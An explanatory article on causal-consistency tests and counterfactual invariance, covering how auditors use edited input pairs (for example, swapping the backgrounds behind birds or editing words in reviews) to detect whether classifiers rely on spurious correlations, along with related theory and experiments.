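# Causal-consistency tests: auditing whether a model relies on spurious correlations

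## What a spurious correlation is, and why ordinary test scores miss it

A causal-consistency test checks what a machine-learning model bases its answers on. The tester changes one feature of an input, keeps the rest the same, and compares the model's new answer with the answer the change ought to produce. If a photo shows a cow in a meadow, the model should still answer "cow" when the meadow is replaced with a beach, but its answer should change when the cow is replaced with a horse. Researchers run these tests because models often reach right answers through features that have little to do with the task, and standard scoring is poor at revealing this.

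A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and returns a label, such as "cow" or "positive". A feature is any property of the input that could inform the answer, such as the shape of the animal, the colour of the grass or a word in the review. Developers collect many inputs with their correct labels and run a procedure that adjusts the classifier until its answers match, so nobody writes its rules by hand. To catch a classifier that has only memorised its examples, they first split the data at random, train on one part (the training set) and score the classifier on the other (the test set). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that both parts then come from the same distribution, so a good score means that the classifier can handle new examples of the same kind. The random split also means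 that any quirk of the training data turns up again in the test data.

### How an irrelevant feature comes to predict the label

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third variable. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 framed the problem causally. Far more called a correlation spurious because it broke down on new data (126 papers) or seemed irrelevant to the task (104). A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still hold on new data. For example, tidal range and the brightness of the night are linked only because both follow the phase of the moon, but moonlight would still predict the tides reasonably well.

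Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on what the developer wants from the model. Auditors can define a spurious feature as a property of the input that predicts the label in the data but should not decide the answer, or should not decide it alone.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the task of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds as its running example, and the well-known Waterbirds benchmark is based on the same task. A bird's type determines its label and also influences where it lives, so waterbirds and water are correlated in the world before any photographs are taken. Water in the background therefore predicts the label "waterbird", although a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. This is called confounding, because a common cause, the type of bird, produces both the feature and the label.

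Data collection can itself create correlations. If the only photographer who signs her pictures specialises in waterbirds, her signature predicts the label. A subtler cause is selection, where the label and the feature both influence which examples enter the data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour et al., 2021) describes a hypothetical dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. Suppose most romantic comedies get that many, but only excellent horror films do. Horror films in the dataset will then tend to have high ratings, even if horror films in general are no better than other films.

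In the best-known medical case, a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospitals learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Bell and Wang recount that the token's position and the prevalence of pneumonia both differed between hospitals, so the model could use the token to identify the hospital and base its prediction on how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues note that the model performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

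### Equal scores, different models

Suppose a photo collection has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and 95% of the birds appear on the background typical of their kind. Model A uses only the bird. It is right whenever the bird is clear, which is 90% of the time. In the other 10% the bird is too blurry to identify, so A guesses, and half of its guesses are right. Its accuracy is therefore 95% on any background. Model B uses only the background, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land. Its accuracy is also 95%, because the background matches the bird that often. Both models get the same score on the held-out test set.

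If we swap every background for its opposite, A still scores 95%, but B falls to 5% because it is now right only about the few birds that originally stood in the unusual place.

The problem gets worse with a third model, Model C, which uses the bird when it is clear and the background when the bird is blurry.

| Model | Ordinary test set | Typical backgrounds only | Atypical backgrounds only | Backgrounds swapped |
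|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bird only | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| B: background only | 95% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| C: bird, then background | 99.5% | 100% | 90% | 90.5% |

A developer who picks the model with the best test score picks C, so the ordinary score can reward reliance on a spurious feature as well as overlook it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between spurious correlation and test loss (the error on held-out data), which implies that using the spurious feature can help as long as the data keep their old pattern. If the pattern will hold wherever the model is used, C is the better tool, so the case against C depends on a belief that the pattern won't hold.

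That belief is sometimes reasonable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors draw around lesions they judge to be cancerous. The ink may carry information that the rest of the image lacks, in which case the model with the best possible test score would have to use it. But a tool meant to help with the diagnosis will be used on lesions no doctor has marked yet.

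The pair A and B illustrates a different failure, in which a model that ignores the spurious feature would score just as well, so training doesn't favor it. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit the data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. The network learned location. It did well on held-out images with the same layout but dropped to chance when location no longer predicted the label.

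D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in full-sized systems and called it underspecification. They trained five copies of the language model BERT from different random starting points and fine-tuned each one 20 times on pronoun resolution, which means working out whom a "he" or "she" refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. They then gave the models template sentences containing a profession, changed the gender of the pronoun, and recorded how much this changed the probability that the pronoun referred to the person with that profession. The correlation between these shifts and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 in some models to 0.51 in others. A correlation describes the pattern of the shifts better than their size, and no model had a correlation of zero, so the models differed in degree, and much less than A and B did. Still, a developer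 could not have learned from the accuracy figures which models relied more on the stereotype.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* collects several explanations for why training settles on the wrong feature. Models tend to learn the easier feature, and they rely on the spurious one when the relevant one is noisier. Large models can also memorise the exceptions to the spurious correlation, which removes the pressure to learn a rule that would cover them.

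### Observing a feature and setting it

Breaking the test score down by background reveals the problem, because B scores zero on atypical backgrounds. But someone must have thought of the background and labelled it, and the collection must include atypical photographs, which it may not. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious correlation through an attribute that occurs with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues against this requirement, since a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. If every waterbird in the collection stood on water, there would be no subgroup to inspect, and telling A and B apart would require new or edited photographs.

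Even with plenty of photographs, sorting examples by a feature is not the same as changing the feature. Suppose we sort the ordinary test set by background and count how often Model A answers "waterbird". Over water, 95% of the birds are waterbirds. Model A labels 95% of those correctly and mislabels 5% of the landbirds, so it answers "waterbird" 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time. Over land, the figure is 9.5%. Although Model A doesn't use the background at all, its rate of "waterbird" answers differs by 81 percentage points between the two backgrounds.

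To find out whether Model A relies on the background, the tester has to intervene, which means setting a feature to a chosen value instead of observing the value it happens to have. In the notation of Veitch and colleagues, X is the input, f(X) is the model's output, and Z is the feature that should not matter, here the background. X(z) is the input that would have resulted if Z had been set to z and all else left fixed. The photographs X(water) and X(land) form a counterfactual pair, two versions of one input that ideally differ in a single feature. Sorting the test set compares the average of f(X) over photographs where Z happens to be water with the average over photographs where it happens to be land. Intervening compares f(X(water)) with f(X(land)) for the same bird. For Model A, the first comparison gives a difference of 81 points and the second gives zero. A model relies on a feature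 when intervening on that feature changes the model's output.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) ran a real experiment of this kind in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. When they changed only the colour of each bar, the network's answers stayed the same, which showed that it had learned to ignore colour. Yet TCAV, an explanation method that works from correlations, gave colour a score of 1.0, as though it explained the decisions. So a strong spurious correlation in the data does not prove that the model uses it. The bars were an easy case, though, because orientation always determined the label and a network that relied on colour would have been less accurate. In blurry photos of birds, the real feature can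 be hard to see, so relying on a spurious one need not lower accuracy.

Error rates mislead in the same way. Suppose photographers stand farther away from birds on water, so the bird is distant in five out of eight water photographs but only one out of eight land photographs. Suppose also that a model, like A, uses only the bird, and is right on 98% of close birds and 90% of distant ones. It will score 97% on land and 93% on water. An auditor who compares the subgroups would probably conclude that the water background causes the extra errors, when the cause is distance. Differences in lighting could produce a similar false effect, or could hide a real effect of the background.

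On a set of portraits of parliamentarians, three commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. But almost none of the light-skinned women in those portraits have short hair, so hair length could also explain the difference. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) generated synthetic faces in matched sets of eight that varied skin colour, hair length and gender, and asked people to rate what each face showed. They also trained two classifiers, which reproduced the original pattern on the portraits. On the matched faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while hair length, facial hair, makeup, age and gender all had significant effects.

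The first finding still holds: the systems did give more wrong answers for the dark-skinned women in the portraits, and that matters to anyone who resembles them. But the matched-face experiment casts doubt on the cause, so adding dark-skinned women to the training data might not fix the problem. Balakrishnan and colleagues, who all list an affiliation with Amazon Web Services, did not run the matched faces through the commercial systems. They also found afterwards that earrings, which they had not accounted for, may also play a part.

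### The test and its assumptions

A causal-consistency test is a set of edits with a stated expected response: no change for irrelevant features, the right change for relevant ones. The literature has several names for tests of this family. Veitch and colleagues speak of stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues use that term more broadly, for subgroup comparisons and for scores on a deliberately shifted test set as well, and call a check on matched versions of the same input a contrastive evaluation. Swapping all the backgrounds and reporting one accuracy figure is a shifted test; asking, bird by bird, whether the answer moved is a contrastive one. The second gives more detail. Model A never changes its answer between the two versions, B always does, and C does so on one bird in ten, which tells the auditor exactly which photographs to look at. (In causal inference "consistency" is the name of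 something else, the assumption that the outcome seen under a given treatment equals the potential outcome for that treatment.)

Any such test depends on assumptions about what causes what. *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)* (Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf, 2025) argues that people who evaluate models should write those assumptions down. It treats a right answer as weak evidence of good reasoning. In one example, a chatbot makes several arithmetic mistakes that cancel out, so a benchmark that checks only the final answer would miss them. Saying that a model is right for the right reasons is a causal claim about how it processes the input, so it needs a causal analysis. The paper adds that observational data alone cannot provide one, because a spurious correlation and a causal relationship can look the same in it.

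Leeb and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an earlier study by Razeghi and colleagues, which found that language models do better at arithmetic on numbers that occur often in their training data. One could draw this as a causal graph with an arrow from frequency to accuracy. Leeb and colleagues point out that drawing the arrow makes it obvious that the experiments established only a correlation, as Razeghi and colleagues had said themselves, and that an unknown common cause could also explain the results. A researcher who never looked at the training data might have seen the same pattern and concluded that some numbers are "difficult".

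Researchers hold back from this because the data often fit several causal graphs, and every stated assumption gives a reviewer something to attack. Leeb and colleagues reply that a causal model can be useful without being perfect, as long as experiments can refute it. That seems right, but their position paper reinterprets other people's studies and doesn't measure whether evaluations improve when designers follow its advice.

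The bird example would require three assumptions: the background does not determine what kind of bird is in the picture, replacing the background does not change the bird, its distance or the light on it, and the original label is still correct afterwards. If an editing tool smudges the bird's feet while painting in the water, the second assumption fails, and a change in the model's answer might have nothing to do with the background.

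## Counterfactual invariance: the formal requirement behind the tests

The test in the bird example compares a photograph with a version of it that nobody took. Veitch and colleagues turned the requirement behind such comparisons into a definition and worked out what it implies for data that anyone can collect. Write Y for the true label. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to the feature Z if

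f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

for almost every input, which means that the exceptions together have probability zero.

The definition is all-or-nothing. Model A satisfies it because it uses only the bird. Model C fails it, as Model B does, even though it relies on the background only for blurry birds. The definition also doesn't require accuracy, so a program that answers "waterbird" to every photograph satisfies it. An audit therefore also needs edits that should change the answer.

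### Parts of an input, and which way the causes run

Invariance is a property of the model, but its consequences depend on how the data were generated. Veitch and colleagues therefore split the input into parts by what each part causes and what causes it. Only the causal links to Y and Z matter here, so they don't list every aspect of a text that might be relevant, such as topic, tone and writing quality.

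In one of their examples, a program predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. X is the text, Y is the votes and Z is the sentiment, and changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction. X_Z^⊥ is the part of the text that the sentiment doesn't affect, which may include the topic. X_Y^⊥ is the part that doesn't influence the votes, although sentiment may shape it, such as a stock phrase of praise that readers skip. The remaining part, X_{Y∧Z}, both depends on the sentiment and influences the votes. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful.

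Here the text comes first and the votes follow, so the input causes the label, which Veitch and colleagues call the causal direction. In their other example, a program predicts a film's star rating from a review, Z is the genre, and replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" changes the prediction. The reviewer writes the text to express an opinion, so the label causes the input, which they call the anti-causal direction. The part of the text unaffected by genre is now the wording that expresses the opinion whatever the genre. Sandler's name can depend on both opinion and genre, if he tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other kinds. The bird photographs are also anti-causal, since the type of bird determines what the camera records.

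In either direction, Y and Z can also be linked outside the text, through confounding or selection. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers may click "helpful" more readily. Veitch and colleagues call the association purely spurious if, given Z and the part of the text that Z doesn't affect (X_Z^⊥), the rest of the text provides no further information about Y. In symbols, this is Y ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z, where ⊥ between variables means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The helpfulness data don't meet this condition if enthusiasm makes reviews more detailed.

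### What invariance looks like in ordinary data

An ordinary dataset never contains both X(z) and X(z′) for the same review, so nobody can use it to check directly whether a predictor meets the definition. But Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor can depend only on the part of the input that Z does not affect, provided that Z is discrete or meets a similar technical condition. The predictions must therefore have the same statistical relation to Z as that part does, and the causal graph determines that relation. Veitch and colleagues call the resulting pattern an observable signature.

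When the label causes the input, the signature is f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, meaning that among inputs with the same true label, the predictions must have the same distribution for every value of Z. The comparison has to stay within labels because the label can itself be correlated with Z. Across all photographs, Model A answers "waterbird" far more often when the background is water, because waterbirds are more common there. But it satisfies the condition, since it gives that answer for 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds on either background. Model B violates it, answering "waterbird" for every waterbird over water and for no waterbird over land.

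When the input causes the label and the association comes from confounding without selection, the signature is f(X) ⊥ Z, with all labels pooled. Comparing within labels would mislead. Suppose that book reviews are always positive, clothing reviews are always negative, half of each are detailed, and a review earns votes if it is detailed or about a book. A predictor that uses only detail will predict "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, as the signature requires. But among the reviews that earned votes, half of the positive ones and all of the negative ones are detailed, because clothing reviews earn votes only if they are detailed. A comparison within labels would therefore wrongly suggest that the predictor relies on sentiment.

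When there is selection but no confounding, the signature is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. If reviews are selected partly for their votes and partly for their sentiment, everything that influences votes becomes correlated with sentiment, even the part of the text that sentiment doesn't affect. Comparing reviews with the same label removes that correlation. The signature holds only if the association between sentiment and votes is purely spurious. Otherwise, comparing reviews with the same label creates a new correlation, because a review that lacks the detail that enthusiasm brings must have received its votes for other merits. The theorem gives no signature when the input causes the label and there is both confounding and selection.

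In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) derive all of these signatures from one rule. An invariant prediction must be independent of Z within every level of any adjustment set. An adjustment set is a group of variables that, once held fixed, lets an analyst calculate the effect of an intervention from observed data. Intervening on Z doesn't change an invariant prediction, so the data must show no association between the two once these variables are held fixed.

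### Why ordinary data cannot replace edited pairs

If the causal graph is right, a predictor that violates the graph's signature is not invariant. But a predictor that satisfies the signature may still rely on Z, for two reasons given by Veitch and colleagues. First, the signature describes groups of inputs, while invariance must hold for each input. Second, Z can influence the predictions in ways that can't be seen in the data, for instance when some values of Z never occur or when the graph omits a common cause of Z and X.

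In an example from Fawkes and Evans, the gap is as wide as possible. Two fair coin flips set Z and a hidden variable to 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if exactly one of the two variables is 1. A bird version would be a Model D that answers "waterbird" if the bird faces left over water or right over land, and "landbird" otherwise. If both types of bird face left and right equally often on each background, Model D answers "waterbird" half the time for every combination of bird type and background. It therefore satisfies the signature perfectly, even though swapping the background changes its answer for every bird.

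Model D is also useless as a classifier. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence alone does not limit how often the output changes under intervention, but their calculation for the binary case shows that accuracy does. If a given answer has probability p whatever the value of Z, the share of cases in which the output stays the same under intervention is between |1 − 2p| and 1. This share can be anywhere from 0 to 100% when p = 0.5, but must be at least 90% when p = 0.95. A model that correctly labels 95% of waterbirds on either background could therefore change its answer on at most 10% of them, which would happen if its errors over water and its errors over land fell on entirely different birds. This reasoning assumes that the waterbirds photographed over water resemble those photographed over land in every other respect. A test with edited pairs does not need that assumption, because the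 same bird appears on both backgrounds.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the required independences, the invariant ones have measure zero. Roughly, a model drawn at random from that set would almost never be invariant. Training doesn't draw models at random, though, and a model that changed its answer on one input in a million would count as not invariant. The result is a good reason not to infer exact invariance from a signature, but it gives little indication of how far real models fall short.

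Fairness researchers have argued over the same gap. If Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the criterion that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness*. It requires that a person get the same prediction they would have got as a member of another group. The signature f(X) ⊥ Z is demographic parity (equal rates of each prediction across groups), and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is equalized odds (equal error rates), so counterfactual fairness implies one or the other depending on the causal structure. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claimed that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are essentially equivalent. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied with a predictor that standardises each person's score within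 their own group. Both groups then get the same distribution of predictions, but whether a person would get the same prediction in the other group depends on the correlation between their two potential scores, and the data contain only one of those scores for each person. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration (the same prediction is equally reliable in each group), depending on how the bias arose. They assume that no causal effects cancel out, which seems least safe for a model trained to equalise the groups.

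A tester can edit a review or a photograph and run the model on both versions, whereas nobody can observe the score a person would have received under different circumstances. The test then assumes that the edit produced the right counterfactual. This is a substantial assumption, but people can examine it pair by pair.

An invariant model can also look bad on ordinary data, as it did when birds on water were farther from the camera. Veitch and colleagues say their main limitation is the assumption that the part of the input unaffected by Z has no link to Z beyond those in the graph. For example, if the photographer who works at lakes has a worse lens, sharpness correlates with the background although neither causes the other. A model that uses only the bird will then violate f(X) ⊥ Z | Y even if no background swap would change its answer. Training the model to satisfy the signature would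 make it discard useful information.

Exact invariance may also be too strict a requirement. Fawkes and Evans show that, for discrete variables, in almost all causal models a function is invariant only if it uses nothing Z influences. If Z influences every variable, only constant functions are invariant. This restriction is mild when Z is an actor's name in a review, since the rest of the review still expresses the opinion. It would be severe if Z were the hospital where a clinical note was written and the hospital shaped the note's vocabulary, abbreviations and layout throughout.

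### When the best invariant predictor carries over to new data

Ignoring a spurious feature can reduce accuracy while the old pattern holds, as it did for Model A. The hope is that it improves performance when the pattern changes. Veitch and colleagues ask when the invariant predictor with the lowest error on the training data is also the best invariant predictor on new data. They consider only new data that are "causally compatible" with the old, meaning that the causal graph and the frequency of each label stay the same, while the confounder's distribution or the selection rule may differ. For example, books might be rare in training and common in use. Their theorem covers two standard measures of error, squared error and cross-entropy.

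| How the data arose | Signature | Conditions for carrying over |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | Causal compatibility is enough |
| Input causes label, selection only | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y, if purely spurious | Association is purely spurious |
| Input causes label, confounding only | f(X) ⊥ Z | Association is purely spurious, and the confounder's effect on Y simply adds to that of the unaffected part |

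The best invariant predictor is the average value of Y given the unaffected part of the input, so the proof must show that this average is the same in both datasets. When the label causes the input, a favourable opinion produces the same kind of wording in both. Bayes' rule then gives the same average, provided favourable opinions are equally common in the two datasets.

The result fails without that proviso. Model A guesses at random on blurry birds, and no invariant rule can do better when half of the birds are waterbirds. Where 90% are waterbirds, the best rule answers "waterbird" for every blurry bird, so the rule from training is no longer the best one.

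The adding-up condition matters for a different reason. Suppose book buyers reward detailed reviews and clothing buyers dislike them. The value of detail then depends on the mix of books and clothing. If product type is the unobserved confounder, a model can't learn the right rule for one mix from reviews of another.

Even where the theorem holds, it compares invariant predictors only with each other. Suppose that a bird in a photograph swims only if it is a waterbird and there is water. Swimming then depends on the background, so an invariant predictor has to ignore swimming, even though a swimming bird is a waterbird in any collection. Veitch and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that the best invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case error across compatible datasets. It does have the lowest if the conditions in the table hold, the association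 is purely spurious, and every value of Z that occurs with one label also occurs with another. Any advantage from using Z in one dataset then becomes a loss in another. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes reviews in which pizza goes with praise and sushi with complaints. A predictor that uses only the food does well while that pattern holds and badly if it reverses, as Model B did with backgrounds.

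Anthis and Veitch measured this trade-off on the Adult income dataset, to which they added a simulated protected class. When they biased the training data through selection on the label, an ordinary predictor scored 87.7% on the biased data and a counterfactually fair one scored 86.1%. On unbiased data, the fair predictor scored 86.6%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one, and matched a predictor trained directly on unbiased data. They could give no simple guarantee for bias that came from wrong labels, but the fair predictor still did better on unbiased data in that case, scoring 82.0% to the ordinary predictor's 80.3%. A predictor trained directly on unbiased data scored 86.7%.

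### Training models to satisfy a signature

Enforcing a signature during training doesn't guarantee invariance, but it might still help. Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with a penalty added to the usual training error. The penalty was the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they match. A marginal penalty compared the predictions for Z = 0 and Z = 1 across all labels, and a conditional penalty compared them within each label. They trained models with many penalty strengths, then edited test reviews and recorded how the predictions changed.

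One experiment used an invented feature so that the edits would be exact. A coin flip decided whether common words such as "the" got the suffix "xxxxx" or "yyyyy". Resampling the reviews then made the coin flip and the label (at least four stars, or fewer) agree only 30% of the time, and left 13,315 reviews for training and 3,699 for testing. Swapping the suffixes gives a pair of reviews that differ only in the suffixes. Since the rating causes the text, the conditional penalty matches the causal structure. It reduced the share of predicted labels that changed after the swap to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for the best marginal penalty. Marginal penalties strong enough to make the predicted probabilities stable also greatly reduced accuracy.

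Two further experiments used real sentiment as Z, with the star rating as a stand-in. In the first, models predicted whether a review would get many helpful votes, a label caused by the text. In the second, they predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, and here the product type causes the text. The researchers arranged both datasets so that 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones had the label 1. They then tested the models by replacing positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa. In both experiments, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to these swaps. The marginal penalty made them more sensitive on the clothing-tag data, though the average change in probability there was small for all models, roughly three to four percentage points.

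The same models were then tested on unedited test sets in which the link between sentiment and label gradually reversed. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply. On the helpfulness data, it was worse than chance once 80% of the positive reviews had the label 1. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy but were somewhat less accurate on data that resembled the training set.

Veitch and colleagues also used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, in which negation words such as "not" are much more common among contradictions. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst) and slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty brought no improvement.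 When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input, which is perfectly invariant but gave a worst-group accuracy of zero.

These experiments support matching the penalty to the causal structure, at least for BERT and for simple edits. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) later proposed a new penalty that, under certain conditions, is zero exactly when conditional independence holds. But even a perfect penalty of this kind enforces only conditional independence, which is a signature of counterfactual invariance and does not guarantee it.

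*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit under shift. It used three text datasets, including clinical notes, that each combine two sources, and took the source as Z. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the main test reversed the ratio. Worst-group accuracy averaged 0.57 for ordinary training and 0.58 for training with a maximum mean discrepancy penalty. Other methods for learning invariant features scored between 0.56 and 0.59. Discarding training examples until label and source were uncorrelated gave 0.65.

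Tan and colleagues made no edited pairs, so their figures don't show whether the penalties made any model more invariant. They suspect that the features of a text that indicate its label may be impossible to separate from those that indicate its source. That would fit Fawkes and Evans's result, because a source can leave traces in every sentence of a document.

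## Deciding how the model should respond to each edit

Counterfactual invariance requires the model's answer to stay the same after every edit. That is right for edits to the background behind a bird, but wrong for many of the features that researchers call spurious. Suppose "not" is more common in bad film reviews than in good ones, and a model takes the shortcut of answering "negative" whenever it finds the word. Although the model shouldn't rely on the word alone, deleting "not" from "not worth seeing" turns a complaint into praise, so its answer should change. Auditors therefore have to decide the right answer for each edited review before they make the edit.

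### Words that predict the label

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position on which words are suspect. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should give any information about the label. If there are two labels, each should apply to half of the texts that contain the word, so p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ. In film reviews, even "amazing" breaks this rule, because it occurs mostly in praise. A competent reader wouldn't judge a review on that word alone, since it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful to a developer who only wants accurate labels. They propose the rule for people who want to know whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

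To model where such correlations come from, they imagine a person who draws examples from a balanced pool but rejects a share r of the negative ones that contain a given word. The remaining examples with that word are positive with probability 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. At a cutoff of five standard errors, a word that appears with one of two labels 60% of the time stands out after 625 occurrences, and a word at 52% after about 15,600.

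Gardner and colleagues ran a test of this kind on SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. A great many words failed, including "for", "to", "there" and "near". They then gave single words, with no other text, to a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it to the 50 least associated. The model gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for words in the first group. One-word inputs are unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so the model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

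A tester who followed this rule would have a very long list of suspect words and no expected response for any of them. Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* separates two questions that the rule treats as one. The first is whether a word is informative, meaning that the label is more likely when the word is present. A tester can measure this from the data. The second is whether the label is invariant to the word, meaning that changing the word never changes the correct label. Answering this requires a causal model of how the text and the label arise.

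In the reviews where pizza appears with praise and sushi with complaints, the word "pizza" is informative, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the correct label. A word can also be uninformative on its own even though adding or removing it changes the label. Suppose a collection contains four sentences in equal numbers. "The pizza was great" and "The pizza was not disappointing" are positive, while "The pizza was disappointing" and "The pizza was not great" are negative. Half of the sentences with "not" are positive, as are half of those with "great" and half of those with "disappointing". Every word satisfies the rule of Gardner and colleagues, but adding or removing "not" always reverses the label.

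The balance in this example is also very fragile. If negation were slightly rarer than plain statement, "great" would predict praise again, and nobody would call that a bias in the data. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word will be correlated with some label, so we can pick out the correlations worth worrying about only by knowing the subject. The best candidates are words that predict the label even though changing them would not change the correct label, so the model's prediction should stay the same when those words are edited.

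### Necessary and sufficient features

The word "not" needs a different test, which Joshi, Pan and He (2022) work out in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They describe each feature by two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) be the label that a text would have had if feature Xᵢ had been set to xᵢ.

- The probability of necessity is P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y, rest of the text). It applies to a text that has the feature and the label y, and gives the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
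- The probability of sufficiency is P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y, rest of the text). It applies to a text that has neither the feature nor the label y, and gives the chance that putting the feature in would produce that label.

Averaging over texts gives one pair of figures for each feature. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They acknowledge that this definition makes nearly every word somewhat spurious, because context can modify almost anything.

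The first case is a review that reads "Spielberg's new film is brilliant". The review would still be positive with any other director's name, so the name's probability of necessity is zero. Adding Spielberg's name to a negative review wouldn't make it positive, so the probability of sufficiency is also zero. The test therefore changes the name and checks that the model's answer stays the same.

In the second case, from MNLI, the first sentence says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the second says "The differential will not grow", so the label is contradiction. Replacing "not" with another word removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary here and a model should respond to it. But "not" isn't sufficient, because many pairs contain it without being contradictions.

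Replacing "not" would show only that the model responds to the word, as it should. To find a model that answers "contradiction" because of "not" alone, the tester has to keep the word and change the text around it. If the first sentence becomes "The differential will stay exactly where it is", the second now follows from it, so the answer should change to entailment, but a model that uses only "not" will still answer "contradiction".

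This test is harder to interpret than a name swap. The new context introduces new words and constructions, and the model may fail because of those rather than the feature being tested. This is one reason Joshi and colleagues got very different results from two test sets aimed at the same feature.

Both probabilities also vary from text to text, so a tester can't expect the same response to editing a word in every text. In "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", the film's name does affect the sentiment. And if one sentence says that a woman was happy and the other that she "angrily remarked 'This will not work!'", the two contradict each other with or without the "not".

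To measure necessity, Joshi and colleagues blanked out the feature in 20 random examples, had a language model fill the gap with something else, and labelled the results themselves. The probability of necessity was 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap (the two sentences sharing most of their words), and 0 for punctuation. These figures are rough because there were so few examples, but a tester who expected every edit of a negation word to change the label would probably be wrong about one time in five.

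Whether an edit should change the model's answer also depends on the replacement word. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence breaks the entailment, but changing "The actor" to "An actor" does not.

Few testers run such an experiment for every feature, and Joshi and colleagues think that knowledge of the subject is often enough. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) relies on such knowledge. It defines a word as causal in a document if one would expect the word, all else being equal, to be a determining factor in the label. By this definition, "boring" is causal but "free" is not, although "free" is frequent in negative book reviews.

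Sometimes the right response is neither a flip nor no change at all. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, discuss film reviews that include a score such as "8/10". A high score can mislead a model if the text is plainly hostile. But if the text is ambiguous, the score is good evidence, and a model trained to ignore it would lose that evidence. Bansal and Sharma propose that a feature should affect the model's output exactly as much as it affects the true label. They measure the effect on the label as an average treatment effect:

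E[Y | X, do(T = 1)] − E[Y | X, do(T = 0)], averaged over texts

T indicates whether the feature is present, X is the rest of the text, and "do" marks an intervention. This number is estimated from the training data, which works only if similar texts occur both with and without the feature.

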